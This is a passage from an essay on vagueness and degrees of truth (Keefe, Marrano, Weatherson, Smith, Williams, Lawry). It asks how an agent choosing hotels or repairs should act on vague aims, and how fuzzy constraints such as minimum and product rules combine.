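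Her other argument is about how freely we can choose the numbers. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers has meaning, as with finishing positions in a race. On a cardinal scale, the sizes of the differences have meaning too. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 30, and the two steps are still equal in Fahrenheit. If degrees of truth were merely ordinal, we could replace each one with its square, which keeps them in the same order. But suppose "the hotel is close" has degree 0.7 and "the hotel is not close" has degree 0.3. Their squares, 0.49 and 0.09, break the rule for "not", under which the second number should be 1 − 0.49 = 0.51.

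A theory with more rules leaves less freedom in choosing the numbers. In Łukasiewicz's logic, "or" can add degrees up to a maximum of 1. If "close or close" is as true as "not close", and "close" has degree *a*, then 2*a* = 1 − *a*, so *a* must be ⅓. Any new set of numbers that obeyed the same rules would also have to give "close" ⅓. Similar equations determine every other fraction. Marrano shows how much the choice of logic matters by comparing Łukasiewicz's logic with Gödel logic, which gives "*p* and *q*" the lower of the two degrees and makes "not *p*" completely false whenever *p* has any truth.

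| Rules | Changes to the numbers that the rules allow |
|---|---|
| Gödel's logic | any that preserve the order and keep 0 and 1 in place |
| minimum, maximum and 1 − *a* | the same, but only if they treat *a* and 1 − *a* symmetrically, which keeps 0.5 in place |
| Łukasiewicz's logic | none |

Keefe concludes that the usual rules for compound statements commit degree theorists to a uniquely correct assignment of degrees of truth, and she finds it implausible that there is one. Łukasiewicz's logic does commit them to this. A degree theorist could avoid the commitment by adopting Gödel's logic, but would then have to accept its odd rule for "not".

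Keefe also suspects that degree theorists confuse two ways things come in degrees. Height comes in degrees, and any numbers assigned to capture the vagueness of "tall" may be just another measure of height. Marrano replies that ordering people by height differs from ordering them by how true it is that they are tall. Degrees of truth stop rising at 1, so two basketball players of different heights can both be tall to degree 1. This answers the charge that the two scales are identical, but it doesn't show what fixes the numbers between 0 and 1.

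### Why 0.322 and not 0.321?

Keefe asked what could make her coat red to degree 0.322 rather than 0.321. Susan Haack had complained in 1979 that fuzzy logic imposes "artificial precision", and Michael Tye later wrote that it replaces vagueness with "the most incredible and refined precision".

Marra (2013) argues in *The problem of artificial precision in theories of vagueness* that this objection conflates a question about logic with a question about meaning. The logical question is whether replacing 0.322 with 0.321 changes what is true. One can build compound statements from "this man is tall" using "and", "or", "not" and "if". Whatever the original statement's degree of truth, some of these compounds are completely true. In Łukasiewicz's logic, two different degrees never make exactly the same compounds completely true, so none of the numbers is redundant. Each degree corresponds to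 one maximally consistent theory, a set of statements to which nothing can be added without contradiction.

The rules of Gödel's logic allow any change to the degrees of truth that preserves their order. Changing a statement's degree from 0.321 to 0.322 therefore doesn't affect which compounds of that statement alone are completely true.

On meaning, Marra asks whether anyone can read these theories as intelligible claims about the man's height. For degree 1 the theory amounts to "he is tall", and for degree ½ to "if he is not tall, he is tall, and if he is tall, he is not tall". In Łukasiewicz's logic an "if" statement is completely true whenever its second part is at least as true as its first. Marra therefore takes the seemingly absurd second theory to mean that the man is neither more nor less a case of a tall man than of a short one. This explains what degree ½ means without mentioning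 a number.

Every fraction, including 0.322 and 0.321, has a single statement of this kind. But even the statement for ⅓ is the odd claim about "close or close", and it is hard to say what an ordinary speaker would have to believe about a hotel to accept it. Marra thinks this question needs new research. The result supports using real numbers in the logic, but it doesn't help an assistant decide whether its hotel has degree 0.7 or 0.699. Marra quotes Hájek's remark that fuzzy logic is about sound inference, not about how to assign degrees to particular statements.

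### Giving up the full ranking

One response is to keep degrees of truth without treating them as numbers on a line. Goguen, for example, allowed structures in which some degrees are neither higher nor lower than others. A degree of quietness might then be a pair of values, one for steady noise and one for sudden noise. One hotel would be quieter than another only if it did at least as well on both and better on at least one.

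Weatherson (2005), in *True, Truer, Truest*, drops degrees of truth and keeps only the comparison "truer than", which he doesn't try to define. He argues that this comparison can't rank everything. Suppose "the room is quiet" is borderline and at least as true as "the room is not quiet". Weatherson assumes that joining two comparable statements with "and" gives something exactly as true as the less true of them. So "the room is quiet and not quiet" is exactly as true as "the room is not quiet". But it is a contradiction, and he takes contradictions to be completely false. "The room is not quiet" must then be completely false too, which makes "the room is quiet" completely true, and so not borderline. The same reasoning applies if "the room is not quiet" is at least as true as "the room is quiet". So a borderline statement and its negation are not comparable.

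A fuzzy logician can avoid this conclusion by giving up another assumption. Those who use the minimum for "and" accept that some contradictions are partly true, and those who use the Łukasiewicz "and" accept that a conjunction can be less true than either part. So the argument shows what one must accept to keep comparability, and people will disagree about whether that is too much.

Weatherson's view also faces an objection, which the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer raised. Adapted to hotels, the objection is that "the hotel at 800 metres is close" seems truer than "the hotel at 310 metres is not close", because the first is about half true and the second is almost completely false. Weatherson has to deny this. "The hotel at 310 metres is close" is truer than "the hotel at 800 metres is close", so if Schaffer's comparison held, it would also be truer than its own negation, which Weatherson's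 argument rules out. Weatherson replies that the objection is plausible only to people who already assume that everything is comparable.

An agent with one condition can ignore this dispute because it only compares the same statement about different hotels. Weatherson can still say that "close" is truer of the hotel at 600 metres than of the one at 800. If two hotels aren't comparable, as may happen with "quiet", the agent maximizes by choosing an undominated action, one that no alternative beats. A finite list always contains at least one such action, but it may contain several, and the ordering gives no reason to choose among them.

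This weaker kind of maximizing can go wrong over a series of choices. Suppose the hotel with the traffic hum isn't comparable with the one by the freight line. A third hotel, with a slightly louder hum, may not be comparable with the one by the freight line either. An assistant that refuses to switch only when the new hotel is clearly noisier could move from the first hotel to the one by the freight line, and then to the third, which is clearly noisier than the first. To prevent this, it has to remember the hotels it has given up.

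### Keeping many assignments

Smith accepts that no single assignment of degrees is correct and holds that many are acceptable. Williams (2011), in *Nicholas JJ Smith*, a review of Smith's book, calls these a "cloud" of acceptable interpretations. One worry is that the cloud itself needs a boundary, so that a curve giving the hotel 0.55 might be acceptable while one giving it 0.54 is not. According to Williams, Smith answers that the location of such boundaries is unsettled, but that this isn't vagueness and doesn't need degrees to explain it.

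For an agent, the natural policy is to choose an action that comes out on top on every acceptable assignment. With "close", this works, because no acceptable curve ranks another hotel above the nearest one. With "quiet", the assignments may disagree about how much sudden noise matters. Suppose there are just two:

| Hotel | Sudden noise matters more | Steady noise matters more |
|---|---|---|
| by the motorway | 0.6 | 0.5 |
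| by the freight line | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| above a bar | 0.55 | 0.55 |

No hotel is best in both columns. If the agent rules out only hotels that another hotel beats in both columns, all three remain. If it insists on a hotel that is best in at least one column, it must reject the one above the bar. Both policies could reasonably be called maximizing, and Smith's theory of vagueness doesn't determine which to use. Averaging the columns would produce a single winner, but someone would have to choose the weights, which would determine the winner.

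Amartya Sen faced a similar problem in measuring well-being, where it is often unclear how much weight to give health relative to literacy. As Piggins and Salles explain, he proposed using a range of weights. One state is better than another if it is better under every weight in the range, and other comparisons remain undecided.

### Are small differences real?

In *Vagueness and mathematical precision* (2002), Cook responds to the charge of artificial precision by treating formal theories as models of language rather than descriptions of it. A model can have features that correspond to nothing in the thing modelled. Cook holds that statements really do have intermediate degrees of truth, but that the exact numbers are a convenience. Large differences between the numbers generally represent something real, while small ones often don't.

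Suppose two actions score 0.700 and 0.701. If the difference means nothing, an agent has no reason to prefer the second, and maximizing becomes choosing any action that isn't significantly below the top. "Significantly" is also vague, and any exact margin would be as arbitrary as the 800-metre rule for "close". The agent also has to measure the margin from the best available action. If it compared actions only in pairs and treated every difference of 0.001 as meaningless, it could go from 1 down to 0.7 in three hundred steps without noticing a loss.

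It also matters where the two scores come from. The hotel function gives 0.701 and 0.700 to hotels at 599 and 600 metres. A different curve could change the size of the gap, but no acceptable curve would give the farther hotel a higher score for closeness, so the agent may as well book the nearer one if all else is equal. If 0.701 and 0.700 are instead scores for the quietness of the motorway hotel and the freight-line hotel, a slightly different assignment could reverse them, and the agent should treat the ranking as meaningless. The useful test is therefore whether the ranking stays the same when the assignment changes slightly. A difference of 0.1 could fail this test while one of 0.001 passes it.

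Marrano's related complaint is that Cook accepts that some small differences are real, such as those that arise when the rules combine statements, but has no general method for telling which ones are. The rules don't provide one either. If the only constraint on changing the numbers is the rule 1 − *a* for "not", moving 0.51 up to 0.99 is allowed but moving 0.49 up to 0.51 is not, so whether a change is allowed doesn't depend on its size.

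### Building numbers from comparisons

Marrano proposes that all the numbers are artefacts and only the ordering is real. Like Weatherson, she starts with the relation "no truer than", but she wants to be able to represent the ordering with numbers. She proves that if the comparisons meet certain conditions, some assignment of degrees agrees with them. On her view, a degree of 0.7 summarizes how a statement compares with all the others, and it is a mistake to ask why the statement has that degree in isolation.

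If every two statements are comparable and the logic is Łukasiewicz's, exactly one assignment fits. If some aren't comparable, a family of assignments fits, each filling the gaps differently. This deals with Keefe's objection about Einstein and Mozart and brings Marrano close to Smith, although for her the family comes from gaps in the ordering. However, someone has to choose the logic beforehand, and the comparisons have to cover compound statements about which most speakers have no opinion. She presents her conditions as idealizations, not as descriptions of how people compare statements.

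Marrano thinks an agent that maximizes degrees should look for an action that no other action beats in the ordering. The numbers are a convenient but fallible way to find one. In her weaker theorems, a truer statement never gets a lower number than a less true one, but it may get the same number. An agent that relied only on the numbers could then treat two actions as tied when one was better.

### Uncertainty needs more than an order

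So far the agent has known what each action would lead to, so an ordering has been enough to rule out inferior actions, but it is not enough when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the assistant can book a hotel 700 metres from the station, which counts as close to degree 0.6, or take a discount offer that assigns the guest to one of two hotels by lottery. The guest has an even chance of getting a hotel 200 metres away, with degree 1, or one 1,200 metres away, with degree 0.1. The expected degree of the offer is (1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.55, so an assistant that maximizes expected degree should book the first hotel, which has a certain degree of 0.6.

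Squaring every degree leaves the order of the three hotels and all the clear cases unchanged. But the certain hotel now has a degree of 0.36, and the offer has an expected degree of (1 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.505, so the assistant should take the offer.

| Degrees used | Certain hotel | Lottery | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| square roots | 0.775 | 0.658 | certain hotel |
| original | 0.6 | 0.55 | certain hotel |
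| raised to the power 1.3 | 0.515 | 0.525 | lottery |
| squared | 0.36 | 0.505 | lottery |

Raising the degrees to the power 1.3 is a mild change that gives the hotel at 600 metres a degree of 0.63 instead of 0.7, and it is hard to see what facts about English could rule out 0.63. If both curves are acceptable, Smith's theory gives no single answer about which booking has the higher expected degree, even though the same hotel is closest on every curve.

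Comparing actions by their expected degrees requires at least a cardinal scale. Multiplying all the degrees by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which action has the higher average. But clear falsehood has to stay at 0 and clear truth at 1, which rules out any such change. An agent that relies on averages in general therefore needs there to be one correct assignment of degrees, which Keefe thought implausible, or a reason to adopt one of the many acceptable ones.

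Some uncertain choices are easier. Suppose one offer gives an even chance of degree 1 or 0.6 and another gives an even chance of 0.8 or 0.1. The first offer is at least as likely to reach any given degree, so it has the higher expected degree on every assignment that keeps the order. The lottery and the certain hotel can't be ranked this way, because the lottery is more likely to reach 0.9 but less likely to reach 0.5.

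Weatherson's ordering gives no numbers to average in the harder cases. Marrano's approach gives definite numbers if the comparisons are complete and the logic is Łukasiewicz's, but it derives them from how statements like "close or close" compare with statements like "not close". It would take a separate argument to show that these are also the right numbers for deciding whether a traveller should accept the lottery.

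## How much should an agent value an outcome that partly fits its aim?

The hotel lottery calculation assumed that a hotel is worth 0.6 times as much as a clearly close one if "the hotel is close" is true to degree 0.6. Theories of degrees don't support this assumption, since a degree of truth isn't a measure of value. Philosophers have mostly examined it through cases in which someone wants one kind of thing and can only get a borderline example of it.

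### Half apple, half pear

Edgington's example is the "pepple", a fruit that is half apple and half pear. Suppose a shopper cares only whether a piece of fruit is an apple, so an apple is worth 1 to her and anything else is worth 0.

If the fruit were hidden in a bag, its value to her would equal her confidence that it was an apple, so a fruit with a 50% chance of being an apple would be worth 0.5. But the pepple is in plain view, and she has nothing left to find out. What it is worth to her depends on how confident a person who knows all the facts should be that a pepple is an apple. Williams (2014), in *Nonclassical minds and indeterminate survival*, shows that philosophers can agree about the sharpenings of a word and still disagree about this. Suppose half of the sharpenings of "apple" include pepples:

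| View of borderline statements | Right confidence that a pepple is an apple | Value of a pepple |
|---|---|---|
| they are not true | 0 | 0 |
| they are true to a degree | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| they are true, and so are their negations | 1 | 1 |
| they are either true or false, but nothing settles which | 0 or 1, unsettled | 0 or 1, unsettled |

(Williams himself asks the question in the other direction, about how far the pleasures of eating pepples should affect one's desire to eat an apple, but the four answers follow the same pattern.)

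Edgington gives the first answer, that how much someone wants apples is independent of how much she wants pepples, even though Edgington's verities have the same structure as shares of sharpenings. So two people can both give "a pepple is an apple" a degree of 0.5 and disagree completely about what a pepple is worth to someone who wants an apple. *Degrees of belief, expected and actual* (Keefe 2016) adapts a similar case of Edgington's. Someone who wants coffee isn't irrational if she has no tendency to reach for a drink on the border between coffee and tea, or if that tendency doesn't grow as the drinks on offer get closer to coffee.

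An epistemicist, who thinks "apple" has an exact but unknowable boundary, might hope to treat the pepple just like the fruit in the bag. Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, explains why that takes a further assumption. Suppose a moral rule gives an outcome a value of 1 if it has a certain feature and 0 if it doesn't, and some outcome is a borderline case. The epistemicist's uncertainty could be about a fact. If she then divides her confidence evenly, the outcome has an expected value of 0.5, and she should prefer an alternative worth 0.8. But her uncertainty could also be about what is valuable, and Williams thinks that kind should stay out of the calculation. The outcome is then worth either 1 or 0, and she can't know whether the alternative is better. Williams leans towards the first interpretation but knows of no compelling argument for it.

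### The Cabinet

A shopper who turns down a pepple may care about taste or crunch and use "apple" as a convenient name for fruit that has them. Survival is a better test case because people usually care about it for its own sake. Williams borrows a story from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, in which a person called Alpha enters a machine, the Cabinet, and a person called Omega later comes out. In Williams's version, some psychological connections between the two remain, but it is indeterminate whether they are strong enough to make Omega the same person as Alpha.

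Before Alpha goes in, a broker offers her a deal. If she pays 100 dollars now, Omega will get 10,000 dollars later, but Alpha will have to give up a party she had planned. She cares only about what happens to herself. Williams counts her life up to the Cabinet as −100, the extra years as +100, the riches as +100 and the party as +10, which gives these totals:

| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
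|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Refuse | +10 | −90 |

If Alpha is Omega, she should invest, and if she isn't, she should refuse. Now suppose "Alpha is Omega" is true to degree 0.7. Scaling the values by degree gives

- invest: 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40;
- refuse: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 90 = −20.

So she should invest. With these values, investing is better at any degree above 0.1, where the scaled value of the riches equals the value of the party.

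The figures would be exactly the same for a different machine that gave Alpha a 70% chance of coming out unharmed and otherwise replaced her with someone else. Scaling by degree therefore treats borderline survival like a gamble on survival, even though a further fact will settle the gamble and no such fact will settle whether Alpha survives in the borderline case.

### From Parfit and Lewis to scaling

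Derek Parfit thought that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness, the links such as memories between a person now and a person later. Connectedness comes in degrees, so Alpha's concern for Omega should too. If they are connected to degree 0.7, the good and bad things in Omega's life should matter to Alpha 0.7 times as much as they would in her own. Omega's life with the riches is worth 200, so the total is again −100 + 0.7 × 200 = 40. Parfit concluded that identity isn't what matters, because identity doesn't come in degrees.

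David Lewis argued that personal identity does, in a sense, come in degrees. He took a person to be made up of stages at different times, all connected to one another above some threshold. Any exact threshold would be arbitrary, so each admissible one counts as a sharpening of "same person". If the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and Alpha and Omega are connected to degree 0.7, their connectedness passes 70% of the thresholds, so "Alpha is Omega" is true to degree 0.7.

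Williams points out that Lewis has matched up two sets of degrees without showing that someone who cares about her own survival should care in proportion to them. Alpha could accept everything Lewis says and still, like the coffee drinker, care nothing about a person who isn't clearly her. To close this gap, Williams assumes that Parfit's valuations are correct and that identity is what Alpha cares about. He then works out how confident she must be that she is Omega.

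Let *s* be the value of Alpha's life before the Cabinet, *g* the value of Omega's life after it, and *c* Alpha's confidence that she is Omega. If she is Omega, investing gives her *s* + *g*, and if she isn't, it gives her only *s*. Its value to her is therefore

*c*(*s* + *g*) + (1 − *c*)*s* = *s* + *cg*.

Parfit's method values the same deal at *s* + 0.7*g*. Unless *g* is 0, the two results agree only if *c* is 0.7, so Alpha's confidence must equal the degree of truth, as in the second row of the pepple table. If she doesn't know how the machine is set, then by the same reasoning her confidence must equal the expected degree. If degrees of 0.9 and 0.5 were equally likely, her confidence would be 0.7.

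The calculation assumes that a life's value is the sum of its stages' values, which Williams admits is a very strong assumption, though common in economics. It also assumes that Alpha's confidence in "I am Omega" and her confidence in "I am not Omega" add up to 1. People who think borderline statements aren't true would reject the second assumption, since they would give both statements a confidence of 0. Williams avoids this problem by replacing "I am not Omega" with a statement that gets the rest of Alpha's confidence. For someone who thinks borderline statements aren't true, that statement would be "it is not determinate that I am Omega".

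The result depends mostly on Parfit's proportional concern. The equation yields 0.7 because that is the weight Parfit's valuation gives Omega's life. If Alpha's concern fell with the square of connectedness, she would count Omega's life at 0.49 of its value, and the same algebra would make her confidence 0.49. So the argument should persuade someone who already cares about future people in proportion to connectedness and thinks this is a way of caring about herself, but it gives no independent reason to care in proportion.

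The result about survival also doesn't automatically carry over to other vague words. Williams holds that different kinds of indeterminacy may call for different attitudes, so the result leaves open what to think about a hotel that is "close" to degree 0.7. Few people have views about such a hotel's value that are firm enough to play the role of Parfit's valuations.

### Smith's thesis about belief

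Smith links confidence to degrees of truth without relying on any view about personal identity. According to his thesis, a person's degree of belief in a statement is its expected degree of truth. If *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the situations she thinks possible, then

degree of belief in *S* = P(*w*₁) × *S*(*w*₁) + … + P(*w*ₙ) × *S*(*w*ₙ),

where P(*w*) is how likely she thinks a situation is and *S*(*w*) is the degree to which *S* is true in it.

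Keefe illustrates the formula with a man called Don, who has one of two heights, both borderline cases of "tall". Let "Don is tall" be true to degree 0.6 if he has the greater height and 0.4 if he has the lesser. Someone who thinks the two heights equally likely should believe to degree 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5 that Don is tall. If she gives the greater height a probability of 0.8, her degree of belief should be 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. When nothing is vague, every *S*(*w*) is 1 or 0 and the formula gives an ordinary probability. When she knows Don's height exactly, only one situation is left, and her degree of belief equals the degree of truth.

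Smith wants a single number because he understands a degree of belief as the strength of a tendency to act. Someone may be unsure whether a dog is dangerous both because she doesn't know its history and because "dangerous" is vague. But when it barks, she can't "both back away slowly and run screaming". Smith argues that because she can act in only one way, her tendency to treat the dog as dangerous must have a single strength.

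Keefe objects that Smith's formula puts an objective quantity where the person's own judgment belongs. Suppose Bob and Cam both know the exact height of Tek, a borderline tall man, but Bob uses the word "tall" a little more generously. It would be natural to say that Bob believes "Tek is tall" to a higher degree than Cam does. But since both know Tek's height, the formula sets each person's degree of belief equal to the sentence's actual degree of truth, so Bob and Cam must believe it to the same degree.

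A referee replied that the ordinary theory of probability has the same feature, because it also uses objective truth values in each possible situation. Keefe answers that people can still differ under the ordinary theory, because they can disagree about how likely the situations are. In Tek's case, people who apply the formula cannot differ at all.

This answer isn't quite enough, because the ordinary theory also implies that two people who are certain of every relevant fact can't disagree, and nobody thinks that is a fault. The difference is that anyone who knows a coin landed heads thereby knows that "the coin landed heads" is true, whereas someone who knows that Tek is 1.8 metres tall can't tell from that whether "Tek is tall" is true to degree 0.5 or 0.6. Keefe is therefore right that the formula doesn't accurately describe what people believe.

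Smith could instead present it as a standard that beliefs should meet, with Bob and Cam both estimating the correct degree. But he thinks many assignments of degrees are acceptable and none is uniquely correct, so it isn't clear what they would be estimating. And if an assistant is choosing on Bob's behalf, Bob's generous use of "tall" is evidence of what he asked for, not an error to correct.

Keefe also doubts that the combined number could guide action. Smith himself says that people shouldn't make ordinary bets on vague statements, because nothing would settle who had won. So a degree of belief of 0.5 should guide bets when it comes from a coin toss but not when it comes from a borderline case. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Rational Decision* argues more generally that two rational people with the same preferences and the same combined degree of belief can make different decisions.

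Suppose a hotel 700 metres from the station counts as "close" to degree 0.6. Another has a 60% chance of being next door to the station and is otherwise out at the airport, so its expected degree of closeness is also 0.6. A traveller who can manage 700 metres with her suitcase, but would miss her train if she had to come in from the airport, has a good reason to book the first. The expected degree alone doesn't reflect the risk of missing the train, so an agent should keep the probabilities and the degrees separate.

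It is also hard to see what would determine the exact values of these numbers. Keefe suggests that to compare someone's belief that a ball is red with her belief that a rabbit is big, we would have to ask a very odd question: if she wanted a red ball and a big rabbit equally, would she choose this borderline red ball or this borderline big rabbit? She might well pick one, but her choice could be arbitrary and give no evidence of her degrees of belief.

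### Choosing at random

Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, develops a rival account in which Alpha considers one sharpening at a time instead of averaging. It suits people who think that "Alpha is Omega" is either true or false, but that nothing settles which. Investing is best on the sharpenings where she is Omega, and refusing is best on the others. She may do whatever is best on at least one sharpening, and she should choose at random, giving each option a probability equal to the share of sharpenings on which it is best. If 70% of the sharpenings make her Omega, she invests with a probability of 0.7.

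The two accounts give different advice even when they use the same number. If Alpha is Omega on 20% of the sharpenings, scaling gives investing a value of −60 and refusing a value of −70, so she should always invest. On the rival account, she would invest one time in five. Doubling Omega's riches would strengthen the case for investing if she scales, but her chance of investing on the rival account would still be one in five, because the best action on each sharpening would be the same.

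Random choice causes trouble when one decision follows another. Suppose the shares are even and Alpha invests. The broker then offers her half of her money back if she cancels the deal, which is worth accepting only if she isn't Omega. If she picked at random again, she would invest and then cancel in a quarter of cases, losing 50 dollars. To prevent this, Williams has her set aside the sharpenings on which investing was a mistake. On the version of the account he finds most attractive, she really makes up her mind that she is Omega, while knowing that she has no grounds for it.

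The philosopher Adam Elga raised a harder problem. Suppose Alpha can decide now or accept a few extra dollars, worth 1, to decide in five minutes, and she knows that if she waits she will choose at random. Waiting seems obviously better, but the rule forbids it because it isn't best on any sharpening. If she is Omega, waiting is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 56, less than the 100 from investing now. If she isn't, waiting is worth −94, less than the −90 from refusing now. One of Williams's replies is that on each sharpening Alpha should assume that she will later do what is rational on that sharpening. Waiting is then worth 101 or −89 and is best on both. This requires her to be certain on each sharpening how she will choose, although she knows that the chance of either choice is one half.

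Because an action must be best on some sharpening, the account rules out compromises. Williams gives the example of a patient on the border between life and death. Doctors can give an expensive and excellent treatment, a cheap and mediocre one, or none. Suppose half of the sharpenings count the patient as alive, and let the options have these values:

| | Patient alive | Patient dead | Scaled by degree |
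|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent treatment | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Mediocre treatment | 7 | −2 | 2.5 |
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Scaling favours the mediocre treatment, just as it would if the doctors didn't know whether the patient was alive. Williams's rule forbids that treatment, because the excellent treatment is best if the patient is alive and no treatment is best if the patient is dead. The doctors must choose arbitrarily between those two options. Williams doesn't claim to show that this account is correct, and he expects its appeal to depend on the reader's view of vagueness.

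The results are hard to accept for the word "close". Suppose one room is 600 metres from the station and another is 900 metres away but a penny cheaper. Each sharpening sets a cutoff, and a room gets full value for closeness if it is within the cutoff and none if it isn't. If the cutoffs are spread evenly from 300 to 1,300 metres, the nearer room is better only on the 30% that fall between 600 and 900. On the rest, both rooms are close or neither is, so the cheaper room is better. The assistant would book the farther room 70% of the time to save a penny. Scaling avoids this because it gives some value to every metre in the borderline zone, which is probably nearer to what the traveller wants.

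### A nearly watertight hull

Scaling gives much worse results for some other aims. Suppose a boat owner asks a builder to make her hull watertight, and the degree to which "watertight" applies falls evenly from 1 for a hull with no leak to 0 for one that lets in 100 litres an hour. A hull that lets in 10 litres an hour is watertight to degree 0.9. If the owner leaves the boat unattended on its mooring for a month, about 7,200 litres will come in, enough to sink a small boat, so the repair is worth nothing to her. If she only takes the boat out for two hours at a time, 20 litres will come in per trip, which she can bail out with a bucket, so the repair is worth nearly as much as a perfect one.

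The mistake can lead the builder to choose the wrong repair. Suppose one method is certain to produce a hull of degree 0.9, while another has a 60% chance of producing a perfect hull and a 40% chance of producing one of degree 0.5. The expected degrees are 0.9 and 0.8, so scaling favours the first method. But if the boat will spend a month on its mooring, it is certain to sink with the first method and has a 60% chance of staying afloat with the second.

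Giving every leaking hull degree 0, on the grounds that it isn't watertight at all, would only move the mismatch between degree and value to a different case. A hull that lets in a teaspoon of water a day would also get 0, even though its owner could use the boat happily.

A more promising defence is to describe the owner's aim differently. Keefe considers that the coffee drinker perhaps wants something that is definitely coffee, which would explain why she ignores every borderline drink. But Keefe notes that someone else may be content with drinks near the clear end of the borderline zone and lose interest rapidly towards the middle. The strength of that person's desire matches neither the degree to which a drink is coffee nor the degree to which it is definitely coffee.

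The builder could draw a new curve that matched the owner's preferences exactly, perhaps by reading "watertight" as "watertight enough for a month on the mooring". Multiplying by the degree would then give the right value. But a theory of vagueness couldn't supply this curve, because the curve would record how much leaks matter to the owner. It would have to change whenever her plans did, even if she went on using "watertight" in the same way.

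Even where scaling seems to work, the degree may not be what matters. Smith discusses someone who is choosing players for a basketball team and wants a tall player, the taller the better. Keefe replies that the preference is for height, so beliefs about who is taller than whom explain the choice without any degrees of "tall". Likewise, a builder who knows the leak rate and the owner's plans can work out what a repair is worth without deciding how watertight the hull is. If the builder knows nothing about the owner's plans, a higher degree is still a reasonable sign of a better repair, but it doesn't show how much better.

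## How should degrees be combined when an instruction has several conditions?

The boat owner wanted only a watertight hull, but the traveller wants a hotel that is both quiet and close to the station, and the quietest hotel probably isn't the closest. Even if each degree measured exactly how much she cared about that feature, the assistant would still have to decide how much closeness to give up for more quiet.

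### Goals and constraints as fuzzy sets

A few years after introducing fuzzy sets, Zadeh took up this problem with the mathematician Richard Bellman in *Decision-Making in a Fuzzy Environment* (1970). They considered decisions whose goals or constraints have no sharp boundaries, such as the constraint that a cost should not be substantially higher than some figure. They treated each goal and constraint as a fuzzy set of possible actions. In the standard version of their approach, an action's overall degree is the lowest of its degrees in these sets, and the best action is the one with the highest overall degree.

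Computer scientists later applied this approach to constraint satisfaction, in which a program looks for a solution that meets every condition on a list, such as the requirements for a work schedule. *Computing improved optimal solutions to max-min flexible constraint satisfaction problems* (Dubois and Fortemps, 1999) describes two difficulties with all-or-nothing conditions. Sometimes no solution exists, though an insignificant change to one condition would allow one. At other times many solutions exist with no guidance on which to choose, so the software often picks one at random. Allowing solutions to meet conditions to a degree helps with both difficulties.

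Dubois and Fortemps think the minimum suits constraints better than goals. One completely violated constraint rules out a solution, whereas people often accept less of one goal to get more of another. But we can't tell from "book a quiet hotel close to the station" whether quietness is a constraint or a goal.

### Three hotels and four rules

Suppose the town has three hotels with free rooms, at 600, 650 and 730 metres from the station. The nearest is the noisiest and the farthest is silent. The table gives each hotel's degree for each condition and its overall degree under the three standard rules for "and" and under the ordinary average, with the best overall degree in bold.

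| Hotel | Quiet | Close | Minimum | Product | Łukasiewicz | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.70 | **0.70** | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.65 | **0.585** | 0.55 | 0.775 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | **0.57** | **0.785** |

The average and the Łukasiewicz rule agree here because the Łukasiewicz value is 1 minus the total shortfall from full satisfaction, and the hotel with the smallest total shortfall also has the highest average. The two rules differ only in how they rank hotels with a total shortfall of 1 or more, since the Łukasiewicz rule gives all of them 0.

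If degrees are shares of sharpenings, each hotel's overall degree lies somewhere between its Łukasiewicz value and its minimum. C's degree must be 0.57, but A's could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.70 and B's anywhere from 0.55 to 0.65. B is best if the standards for the two words vary independently, and A is best if they are linked as closely as possible.

### What the minimum leaves out

Edgington objected to taking the minimum with an example about two balls. One is clearly red (degree 1) and a borderline case of "small" (0.5). The other is borderline on both (0.5 each). The minimum gives "red and small" a degree of 0.5 for both balls, yet someone asked for a small red ball should obviously choose the one that is clearly red. If colour and size are independent, Edgington's verities for "red and small" are 0.5 for that ball and 0.25 for the other.

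Dubois and Fortemps give two respectable arguments for using the minimum. They cite a 1973 proof by Bellman and Giertz that one has to use it if "and" is to keep all its classical properties except those concerning a statement and its negation. They also think a very high degree shouldn't make up for a very low one, so that two middling degrees are better than a high one and a low one.

Lawry (2014), in *Probability, Fuzziness and Borderline Cases*, identifies a situation in which the minimum follows from ordinary probabilities. Lawry starts with three verdicts, clearly true, borderline and clearly false. A speaker may be unsure where the borderline zones of a language begin and end, and so assigns probabilities to several readings of it. The degree of a statement is the probability that it is clearly true plus half the probability that it is borderline. Three readings could give hotel B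 its degrees:

| Reading | Probability | B is quiet | B is close | B is quiet and close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wide borderline zones | 0.2 | borderline | borderline | borderline |
| narrower zones | 0.5 | clearly true | borderline | borderline |
| narrowest zones | 0.3 | clearly true | clearly true | clearly true |
| Resulting degree | | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The compound gets exactly the minimum because the readings form a single sequence from vaguest to sharpest, and once one reading gives a clear verdict, every sharper reading keeps it. Lawry proves that any such sequence produces the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or", and that every assignment of degrees obeying those rules comes from such a sequence. The compound's degree can differ from the minimum if one reading is sharper about noise but vaguer about distance than another. Such readings seem likely for hotels, since a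 guest's standards for noise may have little to do with her standards for walking.

Lawry's result also doesn't explain why the clearly red ball is the better one to hand over, since it would still be better even if "red and small" had the same degree for both balls. Edgington's example can therefore be read as an objection to using the minimum for "and", or as a reason not to choose by the degree of an "and" statement alone.

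### The drowning effect and its repair

Researchers on constraint satisfaction ran into the same problem on a larger scale and called it the drowning effect. Suppose a building project has ten tasks with flexible deadlines, and a late delivery means that one task can meet its deadline only to degree 0.4. Then every schedule in which the other nine tasks reach at least 0.4 gets an overall degree of 0.4. A planner who looks only at the overall degree has no reason to finish any of those nine on time.

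Dubois and Fortemps point out that a solution with the highest minimum degree may be Pareto-dominated, meaning that another solution is at least as good on every condition and better on at least one. A common remedy is to find a solution with the highest minimum and then raise the sum of the degrees without lowering any of them. Dubois and Fortemps object that the first step rules out trading one condition for another, while the sum in the second step allows it.

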